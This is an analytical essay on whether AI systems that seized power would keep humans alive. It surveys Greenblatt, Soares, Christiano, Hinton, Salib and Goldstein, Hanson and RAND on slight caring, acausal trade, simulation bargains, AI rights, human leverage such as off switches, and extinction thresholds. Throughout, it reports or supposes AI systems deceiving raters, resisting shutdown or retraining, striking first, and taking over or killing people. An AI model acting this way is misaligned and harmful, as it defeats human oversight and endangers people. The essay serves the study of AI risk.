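Machines could also want to harm people directly. A machine might threaten people to extract something from another machine that cared about them, or training might leave it with a lasting dislike of humans. Greenblatt thinks such motives are unlikely and would account for only a small part of the deaths, because a machine that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than the fate of the people now alive. Because people feature prominently in training, a machine is also more likely to want them to live. Greenblatt argues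 that even a weak wish might be enough for it to redirect its industry to spare them, but probably not enough to stop it from killing people when that would help it win.

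## Why machines with power might keep people alive

Cars made most working horses unnecessary, and the number of horses fell sharply. Many of the horses alive today exist because people enjoy having them around. Soares uses this example in *But why would the AI kill us?* and accepts that people could survive in the same way if developers built machines that enjoyed having people around. Paul Christiano thinks a much weaker preference might be enough, because sparing people would take so little of a superintelligence's resources. Even a machine that cared nothing for people might spare them if somebody else rewarded it for doing so.

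### Machines built to care about people

Alignment means giving AI systems the aims their developers intend. A machine's obedience may be enough to protect people while they can still switch it off. Once machines hold power, nobody can enforce obedience, so people's survival depends on the machines' aims.

Such a machine would have to care about the people who actually exist more than about anything it could build out of their bodies and their planet. Soares gives the example of puppets that the machine would enjoy more than it enjoys people. The machine would also have to keep caring about people as it became more intelligent, and pass that care on to any successors it designed.

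Developers can't confirm a system's motives by watching how it behaves today. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns that a system that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice, because it could have many reasons for acting that way. For example, a system that is polite because politeness earns high ratings may have no reason to stay polite when nobody is rating it.

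Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, wants AI to protect people as a mother protects her baby, Rogelberg (2025) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said, as Entrepreneur reports. Hinton expects any smart AI agent to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control. According to Fortune, he thinks people will therefore be unable to control a superintelligence. A baby controlling its mother is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one.

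Hinton also explained why the instinct might last. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes him as saying that most superintelligent mothers would not want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die. This is a good argument, since a machine that wants people to live can foresee that removing that wish would endanger people. But a machine that doesn't care about people could also resist a change to its aims, because the change would endanger what it does want. Developers would therefore have to instil the instinct before machines could stop them. If only most machines kept the instinct, those machines would have to restrain the rest.

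Hinton admits he doesn't know how to build a maternal instinct into a machine. Evolution produced maternal care over millions of years in animals whose young carry their genes, and some mothers still abandon their babies. A machine's maternal care might also go to the newer AI systems it creates, which would resemble its children more than people do. If the proposal worked, people would survive and could influence the machines, as a baby influences its mother, but the machines would make the major decisions.

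In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares points out that people can often tell who really cares about them and who only wants to make a deal, so those who only want a deal do less well. He grants that if developers could easily instil something like real caring in AI, the machine might cooperate with people even if it didn't share their taste in art or humour. But developers can't yet look inside a system and tell real caring from a good imitation, so their training may reward both equally. Better methods of inspecting a system's aims would make Hinton's proposal more promising.

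### The slight-caring argument

*Slight caring* is an AI system's weak preference that humans live, strong enough to make it spare them only if doing so takes very few resources. Christiano argued for it in a comment on Soares's essay. He guesses that a superintelligence could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people than by sparing them, so he thinks even a tiny preference would be enough for it to spare them.

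Such preferences are common among humans. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting the environment, honouring gods they may doubt, and treating fictional characters well. Christiano argues that minds tend to have many loosely connected preferences, and that a machine could easily come to care a little about the civilization that created it. He thinks the chance of this could be as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%. He doesn't claim that AI systems will share the human concerns listed above.

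His cost estimate depends on delay. The universe is expanding, and distant galaxies are moving permanently out of reach. A machine that set out today at nearly the speed of light could reach galaxies now up to about 16 billion light-years away. Each year it waits, this limit shrinks by about one light-year. The volume within reach grows with the cube of the distance, so the share lost is about three times the proportional loss of distance:

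share lost = 3 × years of delay / 16 billion

A one-year delay therefore loses about 1 part in 5 billion, and a one-month delay about 1 part in 64 billion. Both are within or close to Christiano's range. He thinks avoiding damage to the human habitat would slow the machine by closer to a month than a year.

How much the machine must give up also depends on what it tries to save. In notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt ranks three options by the sacrifice they require. Preserving the Earth requires the most, sheltering people while industry ruins the planet requires less, and keeping people only as uploads may require the least. He estimates that uploads would take about a trillionth of the machine's resources, which is equivalent to a two-day delay under the formula above.

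| What the machine does | What causes the delay | Assumed delay | Share of reachable resources lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves the Earth | Moving most industrial growth into space | 1 year | 1 in 5 billion |
| Shelters people on a ruined Earth | Building shelters and gathering people | 1 month | 1 in 64 billion |
| Keeps people only as uploads | Scanning their brains | 2 days | 1 in a trillion |

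A machine willing to give up 1 part in 10 billion of its resources would build the shelters but would not preserve the Earth. It could grow at full speed until it had enough factories to build shelters, pause while it moved people in, and then continue. Greenblatt has also suggested that uploading people might save little compared with sheltering them, because the machine would have to find and gather them in either case.

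A machine that valued the survival of the species, but not each person's life, could use even fewer resources by sheltering a few thousand people and letting the rest die. So a machine that cared slightly about humans could prevent extinction and still let billions of people die.

### How much sunlight people need

The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts in all directions. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10^17 watts, counting the part it reflects, so its share is:

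1.7 × 10^17 / 3.8 × 10^26 ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10, or about 1 part in 2.2 billion

The distances alone give the same share, which is the square of the ratio of the Earth's radius to twice its distance from the Sun, or (6.4 × 10^6 / 3.0 × 10^11)².

People could survive on much less. In his sunlight essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 billion watts.

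| What the machine provides | Power in watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 1 in 2.2 billion |
| All the energy people use today | 2 × 10^13 | 1 in 19 trillion |
| The energy that human bodies run on | 8 × 10^11 | 1 in 475 trillion |

The last row understates how much energy people need, because growing food and running a shelter take much more energy than the body uses. But even the amount in the first row is tiny for a machine that can reach billions of other stars. The machine would lose far more by delaying its expansion than by giving up the sunlight.

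A machine would also need few resources to guard people so that they never built a rival machine. The researcher Carl Shulman argues, against Soares, that several superintelligent police officers for every human would use few resources compared with keeping the humans alive, and much less than a trillionth of what the machine has.

### Whether machines would care even slightly

Yudkowsky traces human kindness to accidents of evolution. People traded favours, lived among allies and used their own feelings to work out what others felt. Machines have a different history, so he expects them to have different motives. Christiano disagrees, arguing that if many separate accidents each made people kinder, kindness doesn't depend on one rare event, and AI could acquire it in other ways. AI systems learn to imitate people, who are often kind, and developers reward the systems for treating people well.

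Christiano takes another of Yudkowsky's arguments more seriously. Yudkowsky argues that evolution shaped human motives when people were much less capable, and had little time to remove their kindness after they became clever. But developers keep training AI systems as the systems become more intelligent, so training could remove any kindness they have. Christiano replies that this would happen only if kindness made a system perform worse in training. Kindness might do little harm to a system that proves theorems, but it could handicap one that learns to win wars or drive competitors out of business.

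If Soares is right that making machines care slightly but lastingly about people is almost as hard as full alignment, slight caring would add little protection, because developers who could instil it could probably instil strong caring too. Christiano's argument would still hold if machines came to care slightly without developers intending it. Humans became kind without anyone designing them to be, although one species is a small sample for predicting how machines will turn out.

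### Why it should be people

Yudkowsky's sunlight essay, which compares machines to a billionaire who won't hand over $77, is only about machines that don't care about people. He adds that if developers could make a machine care, people's survival wouldn't depend on the solar system being large, since a small part of the Earth's sunlight would keep them alive.

Readers of *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the same essay on another site, pointed out that the billionaire in its example, Bernard Arnault, has given about $100 million to charity. One suggested a different comparison, in which Arnault takes over a company that earned its founder $77 a year and makes it earn $170 billion. The founder then asks him for $77 a year to avoid starving. Many rich people would agree to pay. Humanity, like the founder, would be asking to keep something it already had, and it would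 be asking a machine it had created.

But a machine that spends a little on good causes may prefer causes other than keeping people alive. Another reader imagined a superintelligence replying that humans are only one of its many predecessors, and that if it gave them a planet, earlier generations of AI would each want one too. Arnault's charity doesn't mean that he would give money to any particular stranger. Similarly, a machine might spend a billionth of its resources to create new minds that it valued more than people.

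Whether this objection works depends on the kind of caring. A machine that wanted to maximize happiness would have good reason to replace people with happier beings, but one that respected existing beings would leave people alone, even though it would never have created them. A reader of Soares's essay thought an AI trained on human culture was likely to acquire this kind of respect, which could apply equally to people and to intelligent octopuses. Humans show it towards nature when they set aside national parks, but they often choose land with little economic value. The Earth would be the machine's most valuable territory at first, because all its factories would be there.

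### Caring about a distorted version of people

Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but if the AI builds an improved imitation of them, he doesn't count that as survival. He points out that people who want to preserve nature might also want to stop wild animals from suffering, and with enough power they might change the animals so much that little of the original would remain. Similarly, living people may satisfy a machine's aim fairly well while its abilities are limited, but something quite different may satisfy that aim better once the machine can build whatever it likes.

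Christiano replies that ordinary kindness responds to what the other party wants. If people tried to help a weaker species and the animals hated the help, most people would try something else or leave them alone. A machine that was kind in this way wouldn't need a complete theory of human wellbeing to know that people don't want to be killed. Soares fears a subtler failure, in which people agree to a series of changes, one at a time, and end up as something they would have rejected at the start.

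The exchange led Soares to think it more plausible that a misaligned AI would keep people around and warp them in some direction it preferred, rather than kill them. Whether this counts as survival depends on the definition. People with altered desires could still be living *Homo sapiens*, though Greenblatt's stricter definition could count them as dead.

A machine's small preferences can also be cruel. One reader of the sunlight essay asked why a machine with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of pleasure in ruling over others or watching its enemies suffer. Such a machine might keep people alive in conditions worse than death. The slight-caring argument gives no reason to expect that survivors would live well.

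### Slight caring and small shares

Some critics say Christiano and Greenblatt are too quick to infer that a machine with a weak preference for keeping people alive would use a small share of its resources to do so. Suppose a shopper values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, and both cost the same. The shopper buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of what a superintelligence could reach might be a whole galaxy, so a machine that slightly liked having people around might still prefer the galaxy.

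A reader of Greenblatt's notes made up figures for a machine that counts each killing as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it would readily give up one solar system to save them. But if a billionth of the resources it can reach is a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, a month's delay would lose it about 1.6 billion stars, and it would kill everyone to avoid that. A machine that always set aside 1 part in 10 billion of its resources for people would have ten billion stars to use for them, which is more than the delay would lose, so it would spare them.

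Greenblatt replies that by slight caring he means that the machine would give up a small share of its resources, however much it has. He thinks people often care in this way. Most would refuse to kill everyone on Earth in exchange for an extra galaxy, because they care about what they do as well as what they gain. His critics think this describes people better than it describes AI systems trained with reinforcement learning. Greenblatt's view has some support, since developers already train language models to refuse certain acts whatever the benefit, but nobody knows whether such refusals would last in a superintelligence.

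### Impatience, neglect and resistance

Only a patient machine would lose little by delay. If a machine valued each year's results 1% less than the previous year's, a month's delay would lose it about 1/1,200 of the total value. That is about fifty million times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach, so caring slightly about people would no longer be enough reason to spare them. Greenblatt accepts this but thinks impatience also makes a takeover less likely, because an impatient machine would gain less from a plan that took years to succeed and would be more willing to accept a deal from people in the meantime.

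A machine might also have a weak preference for people to survive but never act on it. People and organizations are bad at acting on weak preferences. Someone who would give a penny to save a beetle rarely checks the path for beetles, because saving one isn't worth the effort of checking. Greenblatt thinks superintelligent machines would probably act on such a preference, since they would already be planning an enormous industrial expansion and could include a few shelters for people in the plans.

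People might also make themselves harder to spare by resisting. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, expects humans to fight back, so he doubts that they would stand by while industry killed them. He thinks a takeover would cause either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. If people resisted, sparing them would delay the machine by a month and also risk its defeat if it had not yet secured its power. A machine's slight concern for people would therefore matter mainly after it had won.

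### Payment by aliens

Greenblatt gives somewhat more weight to the possibility that outsiders would reward a machine for keeping people alive than to kindness built into the machine. In the simplest version, a machine that spreads through space might eventually meet aliens who value humans and would give it something in return for them. If keeping people alive takes almost none of the machine's resources, even a small chance of such a trade could make it worthwhile.

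Aliens might also judge the machine by how it had treated its creators. If it had killed them as soon as it no longer needed them, the aliens would have reason to expect the same treatment. A machine that expected to negotiate with equals could therefore spare people to protect its reputation.

Soares finds it plausible that a machine would sell people to aliens, but he expects it to store scans of their brains rather than keep them alive. Most people would call that death, even if aliens restored them a billion years later. For the trade to keep people alive, the aliens would have to want living humans badly enough to make the machine preserve them from the start. One of Greenblatt's readers doubts that many aliens would, because they would have to see humanity's absence as a loss that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for.

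### Bargains with agents one never meets

Philosophers and AI researchers also discuss *acausal trade*, a bargain between agents who never communicate. The blog Slate Star Codex explains it with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. The players sit in separate rooms, and each has a perfect simulation of the other's brain, so each can find out whether the other would accept a deal to cooperate and stick to it. If each sees that the other will cooperate only with a player who does the same, they can both keep the deal without communicating.

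A distant civilization that has kept control of its machines and owns many stars might use this bargain to keep humans alive. It would reason that elsewhere a misaligned machine has taken power, one whose only goal is to make paperclips. The civilization would make some paperclips on that machine's behalf, on the condition that the machine spares its creators. The machine couldn't observe this, but it could work out that such civilizations probably exist and what they would offer.

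Supporters compare this to insurance. Before civilizations know whether they will lose control of their machines, each would benefit from an agreement that those that keep control will contribute resources so that the others survive. Sceptics reply that nobody would want to share this risk with a civilization that races ahead carelessly, just as nobody wants to share a cancer insurance pool with a lifelong smoker. Supporters answer that a careless civilization could still join by promising to contribute more if it succeeds.

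Soares's main objection is that somebody still has to give up resources to save humans. They could use the same resources for countless other things, and he asks why they would choose humans over, say, giant gold obelisks. The machine would also have to reason in this unusual way and trust its guesses about beings it had never observed. In a related theory, an agent treats its own cooperation as evidence that similar agents elsewhere will cooperate too. Christiano thinks this could also give a machine a tiny reason to spare people, but Soares says the theory has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has examined it closely.

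### The chance of being in a simulation

A machine that has taken power might spare people because it suspects that its world is a simulation. People who kept control of their AI could run simulations in which a misaligned machine believes it has won, then reward it if it spares the simulated humans. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* defends this idea and traces it to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007. Nick Bostrom later called the idea "anthropic capture".

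Suppose half of all civilizations keep control of their machines, and each of these runs two such simulations. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so a machine that can't tell them apart should think its world has a two-thirds chance of being a simulation. A much smaller chance might be enough. If the machine put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and the reward at a millionth of everything it could reach, the expected reward would be a billionth of everything it could reach, or about 64 times what it would lose from a month's delay.

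Soares and other critics doubt that the machine would accept this reasoning. If it cares about the real world, the number of simulated copies of it may not matter to it, because its choices inside a simulation have almost no effect outside. The simulators could get around this by rewarding it in the real world, but that would be an acausal trade and would face the same objections. If the machine cares about its own experiences, even simulated ones, it might treat the offer as a threat and ignore it. People would then have no reason to run the simulations, since they would know that such a machine wouldn't respond.

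The machine would also have to guess what its simulators wanted. They might be testing a character for a video game, or studying how quickly a machine can clear a planet. People can make their own wishes easier to guess by publishing the plan in advance. But a machine that reads the plan will also learn that people wrote it because they were afraid of losing, which gives it a reason to suspect a bluff.

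## Whether trade, law or rivalry among machines would protect people

Some protections could work even if machines didn't care about people. Machines might profit from human work, depend on laws that also cover people, or need human allies against other machines.

### Why a better worker might hire a worse one

A worker has a *comparative advantage* in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it, even if others do it better. The economist Noah Smith applied this idea to AI in his 2024 essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may one day beat people at every task, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs.

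In his example, an AI can use a certain amount of computing power either to see a patient for an hour, which is worth $1,000, or to do engineering worth $2,000. An appointment with a human doctor is worth $200. If the AI sees the patient, the two of them produce $1,000 plus whatever the doctor can earn at something else, which is less than $200. If the doctor sees the patient and the AI does the engineering, they produce $2,200. So it makes sense to hire the doctor, even though the AI is five times as good at her job.

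The example depends on a shortage of computing power, which AI needs to work and people don't. Each hour of human work therefore frees some computing power for better uses. Some readers told Smith that computing power would become too cheap for this to matter. He replied that a richer society would also find more valuable uses for it, so there would always be better uses for AI than the least valuable jobs.

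A machine that ruled the world could hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI whose only aim is to discover prime numbers. It could maintain its own computers better than people can, but controlling the repair robots would use computing power that could otherwise find primes. It might therefore have people do the repairs in exchange for something it can produce easily, such as a vaccine formula.

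But a machine that hired people would also have to instruct them and check their work. If that took more computing power than their work saved, the machine would hire nobody at any wage.

### When a wage is too low to live on

Comparative advantage doesn't determine how much people earn. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the market wage could fall below what a person needs to survive. *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* notes that the principle also doesn't determine how many jobs there will be or who will receive the gains.

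Suppose the energy and land that support one person could instead run a machine that produces 50 units of goods a year, while the person produces 1. No employer would pay the person more than 1, but whoever runs the machine would pay up to 50 for the energy and land, less the cost of the machine. The person's wage might then buy only a fiftieth of what they need, and someone ten times as productive could still buy only a fifth. People would survive only if they owned enough energy and land or someone gave them enough.

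The result changes if there are too few chips for machines to use all the energy and land. Nobody would bid for the rest for machines to use, so its price would fall to what people could pay. Smith thinks this could happen because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little. Chips must therefore be hard to make for reasons other than energy. But the shortage might not last. If machines used a tenth of the available energy and land, and the number of chips doubled every year, they could use all of it in a little over three years.

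Smith agrees that competition for energy and land is the real danger, and he wants laws that limit how much of them data centers can take. Markets have moved essential resources away from poor people before. Smith cites cash crops, which may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. He expects governments to prevent mass starvation, but no human government could do that after a machine takeover, so his argument is more reassuring about unemployment than about survival under machine rule.

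Salib and Goldstein suggest that more capable machines might ease the competition, for example by building enough fusion plants that chips became scarcer than energy. The plants would provide more electricity but also add to the waste heat that could make the Earth too hot for people.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model how wages change on the way to full automation. They divide human work into small tasks of differing complexity and let machines take over increasingly complex ones. Wages depend on whether automation takes tasks away from workers faster than the accumulation of capital makes the remaining work more valuable. If automation is slow enough, people always have enough work and wages may rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it, wages collapse.

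Wages can fall even before that if automation outpaces investment. Korinek and Suh also find that the fall may be worse if production depends on something in fixed supply, like the land in the example above. But if machines also automate the discovery of better technology, workers and owners of capital may both gain for a time.

According to JVI's *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), a set of slides on the same model, land limited production before industry and labour was easy to replace. Labour became the bottleneck in the industrial age, which gave workers their value, and AI would make it replaceable again. The slides propose compensating workers with a share of the extra output, but machines that controlled the economy would have no need to hand it over unless they respected a law that required it.

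### Whether machines would respect human property

The same prices that leave a worker unable to afford food can make a landowner rich. In the wage example, someone who owned enough energy and land for two people could live on half of it and rent out the other half for up to 50 units a year. People could then live without jobs, as pensioners do, if the machines respected their property.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry more about whether machines obey the law than about whether they share human values. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he points out that people already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with strangers who look, talk and act differently. The strangers need only be similar enough to use these methods too. *Prefer Law To Values* compares machines to immigrants, whom people mainly want to be productive and law-abiding.

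In a passage quoted in a Foresight Institute post, Hanson compares humanity in a future with far more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the inhabitants to respect their property. Hanson expects people to have a long and prosperous future if robots use the same law among themselves as they use with people.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins with the obvious objection that a machine able to steal would seem to gain by it whenever the property, after subtracting the cost of stealing it, is worth more than anything the owner could produce with it. In the wage example, the machine would gain from theft if stealing cost less than 49 units. The essay's author nevertheless came to agree partly with Hanson.

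One reason machines might not seize people's property is that the theft would set a precedent. If young people seized the savings of everyone over eighty, they would risk the same treatment when they grew old. Newer machines also overtake older ones, so a machine might defend the property rights of anyone who could no longer compete, including people.

But machines could adopt a law that protects every machine, however old, and excludes people. The protection Hanson describes works only if machines can't agree on such an exception, or if they fear that those who exclude people will later exclude some machines too. That fear is plausible if some machines are much stronger than others, but weaker if they can inspect one another's aims and confirm that only people will be excluded.

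Machines may also need general laws less than people do. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a lecture summary from the University of Oxford, attributes the value of the rule of law to human limitations. People struggle to process information and coordinate in large numbers, and they show favouritism. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. If machines could settle each dispute on its merits, they might not have general rules that also happened to protect people.

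People could also lose their property legally, through bad bargains, taxes or laws that machines had lobbied for. If they lost 5% of their share of the world's wealth each year, only 0.6% of that share would remain after a century. If the economy grew a thousandfold in that time, they would still have about six times as much wealth as they started with, although it might buy less land. Slow losses are therefore survivable if the economy grows fast and food stays affordable.

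### How contracts could make peace pay

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, mainly consider an earlier period, when AI systems have some chance of escaping human control but would take a serious risk by starting a war. Under current law, companies own their AI systems and may delete or retrain them. A misaligned system could pursue its aims only if it prevented this, so it would have a reason to attack first, and people who foresaw that would have a reason to attack even sooner.

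Salib and Goldstein describe the situation with invented payoffs. Each cell gives people's payoff first and the AI's second. "Attack" includes shutting down or retraining the AI.

| | The AI attacks | The AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| People leave the AI alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 although both could have had 3,000.

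Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted might not prevent conflict between people and AI. Suppose people keep using the AI for their own purposes but offer it something in return for obedience. The AI must get more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so the two sides need more than 4,000 between them. A one-sided attack that yields 5,000 would provide enough for such a deal, but one that yields 3,999 would not. People would also be tempted to break their promise later, especially if they saw the AI growing stronger.

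Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side had won. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as trading computing time for a new vaccine. If each bargain is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 bargains are worth more to either side than the 5,000 units it could gain from a successful surprise attack.

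That calculation leaves out the chance that trade will end. If each bargain has a chance *p* of being the last, the expected total is 3/*p*, which is above 5,000 only if *p* is below 0.06%. With one bargain a day, peace is the better choice as long as the chance that trade will end within a year is below about 20%; with one bargain a month, that chance has to be below 1%. An AI that expected to replace human workers within a few years might therefore prefer to attack, and people who knew this might attack first. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result requires a game with no fixed last round.

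Both sides also have to trust each other, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side and a side that trades while the other attacks gets nothing. Trading is then the better choice only if the other side's chance of attacking is below 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83%. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help by showing the AI that people intend to cooperate.

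Some evidence suggests that trade reduces violence among people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less conflict between them today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases was about to become far more capable than the other and stop needing it, so the evidence applies best to the first years of trade with machines.

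### When machines no longer need human courts

A contract restrains an AI only while courts can penalize it for a breach. Once machines run the police or enforce agreements among themselves, a ruling in a person's favor takes effect only if other machines choose to carry it out. The machines' main reason to keep the peace with people would then be future trade, which could be worth very little to them.

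Salib and Goldstein accept that rights can't restrain machines that could defeat humanity easily and gain nothing from trade. "We are dead either way," they write. That is too strong, because such machines might still spare people if they cared about them even slightly. But Salib and Goldstein expect machines to have reasons for peace long after surpassing people, as long as a war would destroy things the machines want.

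Rights could also help an AI reach that level of power sooner, since it could spend its earnings on weapons or on improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AI systems to copy themselves freely or to improve themselves without human oversight, and would require them to record how they use computing power. An AI could obey these rules until it was strong enough to break them. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights a war would come almost immediately, so at worst rights would delay it. But they concede that the delayed war could be deadlier, because people might have won the earlier one. The delay helps only if people use it to make machines safer or themselves harder to defeat.

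### Whether rival machines would need human allies

If several machines shared power, a weak one might protect people because they could help it against a stronger one, for example if they still ran ports and mines or commanded armies. The weak machine would also have reason to fear that a rival that had robbed people would rob it next.

But the machines could agree to divide human property among themselves. Suppose two equally strong machines each own 45% of the world and people own the other 10%. If the machines split people's share equally, each would own 50%. The attempt might start a war between them. If the war destroyed a fifth of everything and each machine had an even chance of winning the rest, each would end up with 40% of the original total on average. Each machine would therefore expect to gain from taking people's property as long as the chance of war was below 50%.

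People would also become less useful as allies. If the machines' economies doubled every year and the human economy stood still, the human share of the combined economy would fall from 10% to about 0.01% in ten years. People would add almost nothing to an alliance unless they controlled something that money couldn't quickly replace, such as a particular port or weapon. The machines would have less to gain by robbing them, but might still want the land they lived on.

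Many machines would not necessarily be rivals. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies of one AI could act as a single decision-maker if they had the same goals and could coordinate. For rivalry to protect people, the machines would need conflicting goals and too little trust in one another to agree on how to divide what they were competing for, and people would have to be able to influence which side won. Even then, a machine in a close race might decide that protecting anyone would put it at too great a disadvantage.

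### How long human threats would work

Even a side that is likely to lose a war can bargain if the war would destroy resources. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can therefore expect 40% from fighting, and both are better off with a peace that gives each more than 40%. If the machines' chance of winning rises to 99% and the war would destroy only 1%, the machines can expect about 98% from fighting. They would then accept a peace that left people with up to about 2%.

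People might be able to live on 2% of a much larger machine economy, even though 2% of today's farmland would not feed eight billion people. They don't need to match the machines' strength to survive, as long as they can still do some damage. It would be harder to make the machines keep any bargain with them after they lose that ability.

An unreliable threat can still deter an attack. If a successful attack is worth 5,000 to a machine and peace is worth 3,000, an off switch that works more than 40% of the time is enough to deter it. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a *dead-hand system*, which would automatically cripple the production of advanced AI chips if machines defeated humanity. This would harm machines more than people, because people do most of their ordinary computing on simpler chips.

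| What people could do | What it would cost the machines | When it would stop working |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to work | Output from mines, power plants and chip factories | When robots can do the work |
| Use an off switch | Their chance to pursue their aims | When enough copies run where people can't reach them |
| Trigger a dead-hand system | New chips | When machines disable it or build factories beyond its reach |
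| Destroy crops, cities and power grids | Some of what they hoped to seize | When machines no longer value these things or can quickly replace them |

Refusing to work would probably lose its effect first in places with many robots, although machines might depend on human technicians in a few industries for years. Gradual disempowerment could end this leverage before people noticed. Destroying crops and power grids would hurt people too, and machines might doubt that people would do it. A dead-hand system avoids that doubt because nobody has to make the final decision, but an error could trigger it in peacetime, and machines would have a strong reason to find and disable it.

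Threats against the machines are most useful while people still control factories, power supplies and computers. If the machines promised good treatment at that stage, they might break the promise once people could no longer threaten them. People would be better protected if they used their leverage to inspect and correct the machines' aims, because machines that wanted people to live would go on protecting them after the leverage was gone.

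## How hard it would be to kill everyone

Machines that no longer needed people and faced no threat from them would still have to reach everyone to make humanity extinct. A catastrophe that killed 99% of eight billion people would leave 80 million, more than the population of France. One that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000. A few thousand survivors might be enough to restore the species, so even a disaster far worse than any in history could fall short of extinction.

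### Why catastrophes leave survivors

ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, points out that to cause extinction, a disaster would have to kill virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, and leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children. He cites a model in which a nuclear war between the United States and Russia kills more than five billion people, leaving about three billion alive. A rival team of modellers expects less severe effects. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction.

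The long survival of humans and their closest relatives is also reassuring. It implies that natural hazards have had less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of ending the species in any given year, or about 0.01% per century. But people now depend on complex systems for food and power, which may make them more vulnerable than their ancestors were. That survival record also includes no intelligent opponent. Unlike a volcanic eruption, a machine could look for survivors and change its methods.

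According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an argument that humans will go extinct has to explain why four things would all fail: people's attempts to intervene, their biological survival, their adaptation to new conditions, and efforts to preserve what is left. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 30% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance of all four failing would be 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. If one cause, such as a machine that controlled the whole planet, made them fail together, the chance could be close to 30%.

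### How few people could rebuild

A *minimum viable population* is the smallest population with a good chance of surviving for a given period. In 1980 the geneticist Ian Franklin proposed that a population needs 50 breeding individuals to avoid severe inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep enough genetic variety to adapt in the long term. His figures assume ideal breeding conditions, so real populations usually have to be several times larger. In 2007 Lochran Traill and colleagues combined published estimates for 212 species and found a median of 4,169 individuals. The 95% confidence interval for the median was 3,577 to 5,129, but individual species vary far more than that.

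Some estimates of how many people humanity would need to survive come from studies of spaceships that would travel for generations. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated in 2018 that 98 people could be enough if strict rules governed who had children with whom. The anthropologist Cameron Smith had earlier put the number at 14,000 to 44,000, which leaves a margin for disasters on the way. Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organization, writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American, that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species.

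The lowest figures have some historical support. A 2005 genetic study by Jody Hey estimated that the founding population of the Americas had an effective size of fewer than 80. But those settlers were skilled hunters entering a continent full of game, while survivors of a catastrophe might be city dwellers on a badly damaged planet.

The survivors would also have to find one another. If 5,000 people lived in a hundred isolated camps of 50, each camp could die out separately. Even if they all lived together and grew by 1% a year, they would need about 530 years to reach one million. The RAND report that Vermeer co-wrote warns that a much smaller humanity would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe (quoted at length in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*). The risk of extinction could therefore stay high even if enough people survived to rebuild.

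### What RAND found

Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to.

| Scenario | RAND's finding | Main obstacle |
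|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | People are too many and too widely spread for existing arsenals |
| Pathogens | Possible, but the team couldn't determine how likely | Communities would isolate themselves |
| Geoengineering (deliberately overheating the planet) | A true extinction threat, though AI's part in it is unclear | An enormous industrial effort would have to escape notice |

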